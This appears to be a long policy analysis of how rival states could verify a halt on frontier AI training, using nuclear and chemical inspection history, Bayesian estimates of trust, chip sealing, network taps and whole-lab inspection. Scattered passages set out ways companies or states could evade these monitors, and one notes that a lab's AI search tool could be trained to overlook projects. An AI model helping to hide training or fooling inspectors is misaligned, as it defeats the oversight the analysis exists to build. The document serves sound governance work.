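| Case | Who broke the rules | What outsiders could measure | Time before outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | The government | Almost nothing at undeclared sites before 1991 | About 10 years |
| North Korea, plutonium | The government | Samples of plutonium and waste | 2 months, but they never learned the amount |
| Soviet Union, biological | The government | Almost nothing | 14 years |
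| Syria, chemical | The government | Gaps in the declaration and samples from some sites | 6 months to serious doubts, 12 years to finding weapons |
| China, CFC-11 | Companies | Gas in the air outside China | More than 5 years |
| South Africa, uranium | Nobody, as far as inspectors could tell | Uranium stocks and plant records | No breach found in 2 years of checking |

These cases show how states tend to respond once outsiders become suspicious, but not what share of all state reports are true, because they leave out undiscovered lies. Of the three kinds of violator, a company acting alone is the easiest for its state to act against. China could accept the CFC-11 measurements and act on them without confessing to a lie. Iraq, North Korea and Syria defended their declarations because correcting them would have exposed the government itself.

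The Chinese example may not apply as well to AI, because a leading AI company matters far more to its government than a foam factory does. If a US company trained in secret and got ahead of its Chinese rivals, the US government would benefit too. Officials who discovered the breach might be tempted to keep quiet and knowingly repeat the company's false report.

Independent measurements mattered in every case, but they took very different amounts of time. Laboratory analysis exposed North Korea in two months because the inspectors had samples of the material itself. The CFC-11 case took years because the gas had to build up and scientists had to rule out innocent explanations. Even two months would be slow for a training halt, since the US company could finish a large run in about one month.

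What a state would lose by telling the truth helps explain which states lied. Syria would have had to give up weapons it wanted to keep using. South Africa had already decided to disarm and wanted other countries to treat it normally again. It still hid the history of its bombs for 18 months, partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, according to the head of its Atomic Energy Corporation.

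Past lies also reduce the reward for telling the truth. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 even though it was by then cooperating extensively and inspectors could document that it no longer had any nuclear programme. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) recounts the inspections from personal experience.

A government could face serious consequences for reporting that one of its companies had broken an AI halt. If the US government admitted that a company had trained a model for two weeks, China might declare the agreement over and resume its own training. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing that a government has not itself broken the agreement if it promptly reports and stops a company's breach. The Montreal Protocol's members were similarly lenient when Russia warned that it would miss a deadline on refrigerants, but a secret AI model would be much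 more threatening.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that a US company is breaking the halt. The US regulator then reports that it has found no breach. How much this report should reassure China depends on how likely the regulator would be to expose a breach.

If the company is cheating in 100 of 1,000 such halts, a regulator that exposes 90% of breaches reports 90 and misses 10. China then receives 910 clean reports, of which 10, or about 1.1%, are wrong. A regulator that exposes only 10% of breaches misses 90, so 90 of its 990 clean reports, or about 9.1%, are wrong. China learns almost nothing from a clean report by the second regulator, because the chance of a breach was only slightly higher, at 10%, before the report.

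The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence:

P(breach, given a clean report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here p is the chance of a breach before the report, and d is the chance that the regulator would expose a breach if one existed. The formula assumes that the regulator never reports a breach that didn't happen.

A breach is exposed only if it is found and the other state is told. If a regulator would find 90% of breaches but its superiors would pass on only one in nine of those findings, the chance of exposure, d, is 10%. Its clean reports then give China no more assurance than those of an incompetent regulator that finds only 10% of breaches and reports them all.

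The value of d also depends on who is cheating. Suppose China's 10% consists of a 5% chance that the company is deceiving the US government and a 5% chance that the government is running or tolerating the breach. The regulator would expose 90% of the company's breaches and none of the government's. After a clean report, the chance of a breach by the company falls to about 0.5%, but the chance of one involving the government rises to about 5.2%, because the report has ruled out some of the alternatives. The total chance of a breach is then about 5.8%.

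If Washington ordered a second domestic inspection, independent of the first and just as thorough, another clean result would lower the total only to about 5.3%. A clean result from an outside check that exposes only half of the breaches of either kind would lower it to about 3.0%. So a fairly weak outside check can be worth more to China than a very good domestic one, as long as it doesn't rely on the same evidence or officials.

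The percentages in these examples are invented, and governments would dispute all of them, but the formula still helps to explain Iraq before 1991. Inspectors who went only to declared sites had almost no chance of finding a factory elsewhere (d was close to zero), so years of clean reports did little to show that Iraq had no such factory.

### What outsiders could measure about AI

A training run needs large amounts of chips and electricity, which are its nearest equivalents to a gas that drifts across a border and can be detected abroad. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), verifiers can already check, or will soon be able to check, things such as how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how it is divided between training and inference. The board advises the UN, but the brief does not represent the UN's position.

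The number of chips is the figure that outsiders have the best chance of measuring. The board notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. If the US government declared that the halted developer had 100,000 AI chips, but records from manufacturers and shippers pointed to 130,000, someone would have to explain the difference. The US government would find it harder to count chips that China designs and makes at home.

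Power use is easier to observe from a distance but provides less information. If the US government reports that the company has switched off 60,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, the site's power use should have fallen from about 130 megawatts to about 52. If satellite images of the cooling equipment suggested that the site was running close to full power, the report would probably be false. A reading near 52 megawatts would not show what the remaining 40,000 accelerators were doing, and they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days.

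Foreign experts could also test the models a company sells. If its products suddenly became much better during a halt, that would be suspicious, though the company might have found a better way to use an old model. The test would miss a new model that the company used only internally, and a company automating its own research would probably keep its new model internal.

The board warns that developers can get around checks based on where chips are by renting data centre capacity in another country. The US government could then truthfully report that no training was taking place on its territory while an American company trained a model abroad. States should therefore report both what happens on their territory and what their companies do abroad. Verifiers could then compare one state's figures with another's. If the United States reported that the company was renting 40,000 chips in another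 country and that country reported 60,000, at least one of the figures would be wrong.

The IAEA compares a state's reports with what its inspectors find and what it learns from other sources, such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other states (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a public database of such sources for AI, including data on chip shipments, because they would not need any government's permission. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be more useful for a halt, but Krawec rates it as much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

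### What AI companies already report

The board observes that rules in the EU, the United States and China require AI developers to document and report on their own systems, but that this reporting does not replace outside verification. The existing duties don't even produce the self-reports that a training halt would need. The EU's rules cover only models meant for its market, and California's don't require a list of chips or training runs. None of these laws requires a government to share any information with a rival state.

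If the US government told China today that no company had reported a forbidden training run, the statement would be nearly worthless even if true, because no federal law requires companies to report such runs. In the formula, d would be close to zero and China's estimate would stay at about 10%.

The board describes a better arrangement that researchers are discussing, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access, and during a halt it would refuse access. The verifier would then have a second source with its own records and its own legal risk if it lied. This would work only for the chips that the US company rents from others, because in its own data centres the developer and the supplier are the same company.

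Self-reporting may still have to come first. The board expects that advanced checks built into chips would take a few years to develop and install widely, and suggests starting with self-reporting, hard-to-falsify audit trails, or both. States could make those early reports much more useful by including details that others can check. North Korea was caught because it declared a quantity of plutonium and the date when it was made. If it had said only that its nuclear work was peaceful, the laboratory would have had much less to test.

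For the US company, a useful national report would give the serial number and location of each accelerator, the hours it spent on each kind of work, and every contract for chips abroad. The original logs would also have to be kept, even if foreigners had no right to see them yet. South Africa could prove its account of 15 years of production only because the records happened to survive.

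## What international inspectors can check in another country

A serial number in a national report is useful to a rival state only if someone that state trusts can check it against the chip. IAEA inspectors have done this kind of work on uranium and plutonium in other countries since the early 1960s. Many of their methods would work on AI chips, but some depend on physical properties that chips don't have.

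### How nuclear inspectors work

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the design of the plants that handle it. Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. Between one stock-take and the next, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be zero apart from measurement errors, but those can be large. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of about 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb, so enough plutonium for ten bombs could go missing without being detected from the accounts alone.

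Inspectors therefore visit the plant to compare the accounts with the material. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send small samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. Before leaving, they seal containers so that they can tell later whether anyone has opened them, and set up cameras in tamper-evident boxes. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, they don't have to measure everything again next time. The agency aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it could be used in a bomb.

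These methods work on material that a state has declared, and Iraq's case showed that they reveal little about anything else. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. States that accept it also report on activities such as uranium mining, making parts for enrichment machines, and fuel research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to check for uranium particles, which may reveal secret enrichment years later.

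### What carries over to accelerators

The declarations, stock-takes, seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections can also be applied to AI accelerators. Counting accelerators should be easier than accounting for material in a plutonium plant, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. States could also declare their chip factories, their makers of networking equipment and the data centres they are building, as an equivalent to the wider reporting in nuclear safeguards.

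Inspectors can't detect past AI training by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, as they do to find traces of nuclear material. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same a month later as one that answered customers' questions. The company can also delete the logs and copy the model onto a few drives. Inspectors therefore have to record evidence while the chips are running or make sure that the chips can't run.

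Nuclear inspectors can also measure the difference between ordinary reactor fuel, which usually contains uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons material, which is enriched to about 90%. By contrast, the same AI accelerator can switch between serving customers and training a model within a day. Some companies sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that a determined state might be able to train models on them. It suggests designing new chips that cannot be used for training.

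The IAEA's timetable would also be too slow. The US company could complete a large run in about 29 days, so inspectors who met the agency's strictest goal of detecting a breach within one month might find it just after the run had finished.

### Counting, sealing and filming the chips

Suppose a worldwide halt is in force and international inspectors arrive at the US company's data centres. The company has declared that 60,000 of its accelerators are switched off and that the other 40,000 are serving customers with existing models.

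The inspectors start by picking serial numbers at random from the declaration and asking to see those chips. If the company has secretly moved 3,000 of the 60,000 idle accelerators to another building, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it has moved only 600, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The company might put false labels on dummy circuit boards, so the inspectors should switch on and test some of the chips they pick. They can then attach their own tags with patterns that are hard to copy.

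*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could be counting chips and checking their identities within a year, and MIRI thinks in-person inspections could start almost immediately. Making sure that inspectors have a complete list of chips would be harder. They could register new AI chips at the factories that make them, of which there are fewer than 20, but millions of older chips are already in use and no central body has tracked them.

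Next, the inspectors seal the idle machines. If each server holds eight accelerators and each rack holds four servers, 60,000 accelerators fill 1,875 racks. At five minutes per rack, one team would take about 156 hours to disconnect and seal them all, so ten teams could finish in two working days. Cameras above the racks would then show whether anyone had moved a chip or reconnected a cable.

Inspectors can also check what leaves a site. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked large loads as they left. The factory was still allowed to make one missile that had a part much like part of a banned one, so the inspectors also used X-rays. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a factory in Utah. Guards at a data centre would have to search bags as well as lorries, because an accelerator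 can fit in a suitcase.

Chips might one day report their own location. A chip would reply to servers in several places, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. It would prove its identity with a secret digital key stored inside it. A state that extracted the key could make another chip answer in the original chip's place, and according to *Mechanisms*, existing chips probably do not protect their keys well enough against the most capable states.

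Sealing is a strong but expensive check. At roughly $2 an hour each, the 60,000 idle accelerators represent about $2.9 million of computing a day. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow operators to turn the data centres back on.

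### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could let the company keep 40,000 accelerators running but restrict the connections between them. *Mechanisms* describes this as one of the most promising near-term methods. The company would divide its accelerators into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and only slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the cables and networking equipment and then film them, without needing to read any code.

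This would obstruct training because pods that train one model together have to share their corrections to its parameters, the stored numbers that training adjusts. A large model may have a trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, every exchange involves about 2 terabytes. A connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 2.3 days to send that, while ordinary training runs exchange corrections every few seconds. The same connection could carry about 10 million characters of text a second, which is plenty for answering customers' questions.

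A single pod would be too small for a frontier run. At the speed assumed in this example, 128 accelerators would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, though they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

The limit would be less effective against newer training methods, some of which exchange corrections hundreds of times less often. It would also interfere with legitimate services that handle images or video. Negotiators would need to be able to lower the limit as training methods improved, and companies with products built around the old limit would probably object.

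Measuring power use or network traffic from outside is less intrusive but easier to fool. *Mechanisms* gives the example of a state that slows its training by 20% to make it look like inference. Inspectors could improve the check by reading the code once, recording how much power the approved work uses, and comparing later measurements with that record.

### Repeating a sample of the computations

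International inspectors, like a national regulator, could check a running data centre by repeating a sample of its work. This is a form of "inference-only verification", Lui's (2026) term in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* for methods meant to establish that monitored chips only run permitted models.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, sets out a design for this. With some simplification, it would work as follows at the US company:

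1. Devices called network taps copy the data going into and out of groups of accelerators.
2. The company keeps the data, but inspectors immediately receive a hash of it, which would expose any later change.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the recorded work at random. The company loads the original questions, answers and model into a separate, closed group of computers.
4. Those computers run the model on the same questions and report whether the answers match.
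5. The inspectors compare the amount of confirmed work with what the accelerators could have done in that time.

Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could add taps to any existing AI data centre without waiting for new chips. Taps also give inspectors a record separate from the company's own logs.

Step 5 is a form of compute accounting. If an accelerator could have produced 4 million words in an hour but the confirmed answers contain only 2 million, half of the hour is unexplained, even if every answer is genuine.

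The sample can be small. In 30 days, 40,000 accelerators provide 28.8 million accelerator hours. Repeating one hour in 10,000 would take 2,880 hours, or a month on four accelerators of the same speed. If the company had falsified 0.1% of its hours, equivalent to 40 accelerators training all month, the sample would have about a 94% chance of including at least one false hour.

One remaining problem is that the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Engineers can remove this variation, and some inference software already does. But unless all the company's inference worked that way, the inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within them.

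Both sides must also trust the computers that repeat the calculation. The US company would worry that these computers might leak its model, and China would worry that they might report false matches. The working paper proposes running the calculation on several different systems and comparing the results. If China supplied one system and the United States another, a false match would require both systems to be wrong in the same way. Engineers would also disconnect the systems from outside networks and wipe their memory after each test.

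Cryptography might eventually make much of the repetition unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that the model generated a given answer. Earlier methods could take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with billions of parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Anthropic presents FlashProve as progress and suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. But inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chip's time, because a proof that a permitted model wrote an answer does not rule out other work on the same chip.

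### Why inference-only checks are not enough

Researchers are increasingly interested in verifying inference first and training later. In a post published on 1 December 2026, Lui cautions against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui does not call this approach useless or argue for rushing into training verification, which would check that any training stayed within agreed limits. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

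The caution is sensible, partly because inference can contribute to forbidden training. The US company could use a permitted model to generate attempts at a task in an inspected data centre, where every answer would pass the checks because the permitted model wrote it. A smaller hidden site could then train a new model on those attempts.

The permitted model can also do AI research. An inspector can confirm that the model wrote an answer without learning whether the answer contained a better training algorithm. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a store of unused improvements. These could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumed, or another country could steal them. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what the company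 used its model for, which means reading at least some of the questions and answers.

Inference-only checks would also be inadequate if the parties later wanted to allow some training, for example to make models safer. Repeating a sample of a training run is harder than repeating a sample of inference, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. The company would have to save copies of the model at many points during training so that inspectors could start from one of them. If a halt began without a way to check limited training, it might have to stay total for longer than its members wanted, which would give them a reason to leave.

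Inference checks are still worth developing first, because they are easier and would reduce the cost of a halt. Neither they nor training verification solves the problem of hidden chips. Lifland points out that a company can get around almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on computing power that nobody is effectively monitoring.

### What is ready in late 2026

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from both countries and elsewhere, divide verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries can accept. In general, methods that rely on people and ordinary equipment are ready, while those meant to replace human access are not.

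| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, tagging and sealing chips | Usable now | Misses chips that nobody declared |
| Cameras and guards at exits | Usable now | Do not show what a running chip is computing |
| Interviews and reading logs | Usable now | People can lie and companies can falsify logs |
| Slow links between pods | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | Some training methods need little communication |
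| Network taps | Early designs, not ready to rely on against a state | May miss work done inside a group of chips |
| Repeating a sample of inference | Prototypes | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Prototypes | Covers the answer, not the chip's remaining time |
| Chips that securely report their location or work | Not ready | A state may extract the keys or tamper with the chips |

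Baker and colleagues recommend combining several largely independent methods. They describe six: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If a state tampers with a power meter, for example, a technician may still report it. In 2025 they judged that whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

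### Inspecting a whole company

If the technical tools are not ready, states could give human inspectors more access instead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies.

The inspectors would work beside the staff in offices and data centres. They could read the company's messages, work records, code and data on how it uses its accelerators, but could not change anything or start a computing job. They could question employees about their work and examine equipment. Much of the monitoring already exists. Companies save logs of experiments, and AI Frontiers says most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Inspectors could use AI systems to search this material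 and flag possible violations for a person to review.

This would let inspectors check compliance with rules more detailed than a FLOP limit. To enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, for instance, they could start with the jobs using the most computing power and find out what each was for. They could limit how long AI agents may work without supervision and stop them from launching training runs. They could also examine the data used to train existing models further, and allow work on safety or medicine while forbidding work that made the models more capable in general.

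Chinese inspectors at the US company could ask an engineer to explain a computing job, then read the messages the engineer sent while it was running. China would also find its own inspectors' findings easier to believe than a US regulator's report. Other countries might be less satisfied, because they would have to rely on what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them. An international inspectorate with the same access could report to every member, but its staff would first have to agree on what they had found.

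Such broad access raises an obvious risk of espionage. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' secrets are already easy for states to steal.

### Does whole-lab inspection need new technology?

AI Frontiers says that inspectors could do all this "without needing a single new invention". This is true of many of the tasks, since a person can already read a log, follow a cable or question an engineer. *Mechanisms* similarly finds that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

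A company or state that wants to cheat can prepare for inspectors who read its logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record the user, time, chip type and purpose of their computing work, and that outside auditors check the published totals. They conclude that the basic version of their proposal would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could hold the error to about 6%.

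If the US company could hide 6% of its 100,000 accelerators, those 6,000 chips would need about 16 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 48 days for 10²⁵. That would be acceptable only if the halt had a high compute limit. Whole-lab inspectors would have more evidence than Dean and Larsen's auditors, including employees' messages. But a government might help the company cheat, and employees who know that inspectors read their messages can talk in person.

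Searching the records would also be difficult without reliable AI. A frontier company's staff and AI agents produce far more code and messages than a team of inspectors could read. Inspectors could search them with the company's AI system, but the company may have trained it to overlook certain projects. If they bring their own system, the company will worry about what it copies or remembers. AI systems that can do the searching exist, but one that rival states both trust to do it would be new.

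Undeclared sites are a larger gap, because whole-lab inspection covers only known companies. To find these sites, AI Frontiers proposes using chip makers' production and sales records, satellite images and electricity data. According to AI Frontiers, the United States and China could use these sources to measure confidently how many chips exist. That is optimistic for the millions of chips already sold, because some have changed owners and a government is unlikely to disclose the serial numbers of chips it has put in a military laboratory.

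AI Frontiers also compares its proposal with the nuclear arms treaties under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspections show that bitter rivals can accept foreign inspectors at very secret sites. But counting warheads was simpler than inspecting AI, because an inspector could check the number on a missile without knowing how they worked. An AI inspector has to understand what a program does, and the program may change by the next day.

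Whole-lab inspection could begin without new technology, and it would make a large secret training run inside a known company much riskier. It would be most convincing if most accelerators were switched off and sealed, because inspectors would have fewer running jobs to understand. If tens of thousands of chips stayed in use and a state was helping to hide a breach, inspectors would still want independent network taps and a way to repeat the computations.

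### How domestic law lets inspectors in

Even when an international agreement provides for access, inspectors can enter a building only as the host country's law allows. The US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. These include a company's protection against unreasonable searches.

Congress dealt with this problem for chemical plants in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. International inspectors cannot enter a US site without the US government's authorisation, and federal officials accompany them. The government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses, the government, not the inspectors, can ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, similar to the one a workplace safety inspector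 needs. If another state has requested the inspection because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Willfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

A similar law could let inspectors into the US company's data centres, but some details would have to change. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many chemical plants get at least 48 hours' notice of routine inspections. That may be too little time for a plant to remove every trace of a banned chemical, but an AI company can stop a training job in seconds. Seals, cameras and network taps would have to keep working between visits, so the law should authorise them for the whole halt. Otherwise the government might need a new warrant each time an inspector wanted to replace a camera.

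Whole-lab inspection would need even broader permission, because inspectors would read employees' messages every day. Congress could make this access a condition of a licence to own large numbers of accelerators. A company would probably challenge the condition in court, so it would be safer to pass the law before a halt than during one.

The 1998 act also lets the president refuse an inspection of any US facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention gives its members no such general right. The Senate also made ratification conditional on keeping chemical samples collected in the United States out of foreign laboratories. Under a similar rule for AI, the computers repeating the US company's work would have to be in the United States, and Chinese experts would need access to them there to check them.

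A power to refuse inspections on national security grounds would do more damage to an AI halt than to the chemical weapons ban. Most chemical plants have little to do with national security, but a president could plausibly say that every frontier AI data centre does. US officials could then keep inspectors out of the data centre they most needed to check without breaking American law. The US additional protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, has a comparable exception for activities of direct national security significance. That exception does not hide a breach of a promise not to build bombs, because the United States is a recognised nuclear weapons state, but a similar exception in an AI halt could hide the training that the United States had agreed to stop.

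China could use its own laws in the same way. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It's unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as such a body, so a Chinese engineer who shared data with inspectors without approval would be taking a serious risk. China would need to change the law or approve the inspectors' access in advance.

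If negotiators cannot persuade either government to give up its right to refuse inspections, they could still require a government that refuses to tell the other members immediately which site it closed to inspectors and when. It would also have to let inspectors watch the exits and measure the electricity supply while the dispute continued. At a site the size of the US company's, 130 megawatts of unexplained power would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary military secret.

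## Protecting secrets when the inspectors come from a rival

A government that keeps inspectors out of a data centre may be hiding a training run, or it may be keeping to the halt and hiding something else, such as military work in the next hall. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of exposing such secrets has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off.

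### Enough access, but not too much

Inspectors need enough access that they would probably catch a cheat. But if they learn too much, their government may prefer to use the information in an attack or an arms race rather than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and another monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

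[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheat loses from the agreement when the other side finds out, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 20%, the monitor needs at least a 63% chance of detecting the arming. Raising λ alone to 25% raises the required chance to 87%. So the faster a company could finish a forbidden run, the more access inspectors need. But if any access that gave more than a 50% chance of detection would expose too many secrets, the two states could not make a deal in either case.

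Without the trade-off, the model always produces a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can safely open every door.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so verifying a limit would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its lack of equipment, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Earlier scholars explained such failures more by domestic politics, and the historical cases are too few to show how often the trade-off between verifying limits and protecting secrets was decisive.

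AI accelerators are more like aircraft factories than battleships, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided this problem by banning all motor vehicles, but that would have severely disrupted civilian life. Sealing every accelerator would be a similar solution. Inspectors would need to learn very little about the company, but its customers would lose the service.

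### What a rival could learn

The halted US company has three main kinds of secret: its models, its methods and the work it does for the government.

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the easiest secret to steal in one go. A trillion of them take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A thief could run the model immediately without understanding how the company made it. A halt makes this theft more valuable, because nobody is supposed to be training a better model. Inspectors rarely need the weights, since they can identify a model by its hash and have a closed group of computers repeat a sample of its work.

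Methods are harder to protect because an inspector can remember them, and a better way to train a model may take only a few sentences to explain. Inspectors don't need to read training code to confirm that chips are off, but they may have to read some of it to check that restricted research has stopped.

Secrets are hardest to protect where chips are used for military work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster of chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. Inspectors could learn which sites support national security and how quickly the country could bring more computing into use. They would also see where the power enters the building, which would help someone planning to bomb it.

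Suppose 5,000 of the US company's accelerators run Pentagon work in a locked hall. If inspectors can't enter, those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. The Pentagon could move its work to a separate site before the halt begins, so that inspectors could see everything at the company. But the new site would still need some checks, such as a declared number of chips, slow connections between them and a meter on the electricity supply.

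Daley warns that even harmless-looking data can reveal secrets when someone combines enough of it. Regular reports of chip use may show how often a company runs experiments, and records of breakdowns may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. States that fear this restrict what they share. That leaves more doubt about compliance and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access.

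### The UN inspections in Iraq

From 1991 a UN commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Many of its experts were on loan from governments, including the US government, which was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

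Iraq had made false declarations before, so the inspectors had good reason to be intrusive. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so answering questions about its work could help an assassin. Most of Iraq's obstruction concerned sites tied to Saddam's security.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior US officials took Iraq's continued obstruction as evidence that it still had something to hide. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. In early 1999, US newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its own staff,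 but Iraq kept it out until November 2002.

A government might refuse an inspection because it is hiding a breach or because it fears spying, so a refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that the United States is breaking an AI halt, and the US government then refuses an inspection. If a guilty government would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one that feared spying would refuse 60% of the time, China should raise its estimate only to about 14%. If safeguards cut an innocent government's refusal rate to 5%, China should raise its estimate to about 67%. Protecting secrets therefore helps the inspecting state too, because a government that still refuses has fewer innocent reasons to do so.

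### American and Russian inspectors

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

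The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the missile ban that put American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. It later realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, it proposed continuous checks at one production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman report that the negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the checks were good enough.

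The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the two countries had destroyed the banned missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile of the banned type, which Russia denied. By then neither country could send inspectors under the treaty, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An AI halt should keep its inspections for as long as the ban lasts, because a country can start training again much faster than it can develop a missile.

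New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which could stay under covers that hid their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in 2020 because of the pandemic. They extended the treaty by five years in early 2021, and *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) noted the collective relief at the extension shortly afterward.

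The inspections never resumed. Russia barred them in August 2022, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process. Satellites could still photograph missile silos, but they couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, and the US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was within the limit. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

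Reciprocal inspections can work for years between enemies and then stop because of an unrelated dispute. If China expelled American inspectors over Taiwan, for example, satellites would still show that its data centres were running, but not whether they were training models. Negotiators could agree in advance to keep sensors and seals in place during a dispute. A government could still disable them, but the other side would know the same day.

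### Who picks the inspectors, and who can refuse them

The simplest arrangement is for each country to choose the inspectors it sends. China would believe its own inspectors, and the United States would have to treat them well if it wanted the same treatment for Americans in China. But each side would expect the other to send spies, or to question the inspectors when they came home.

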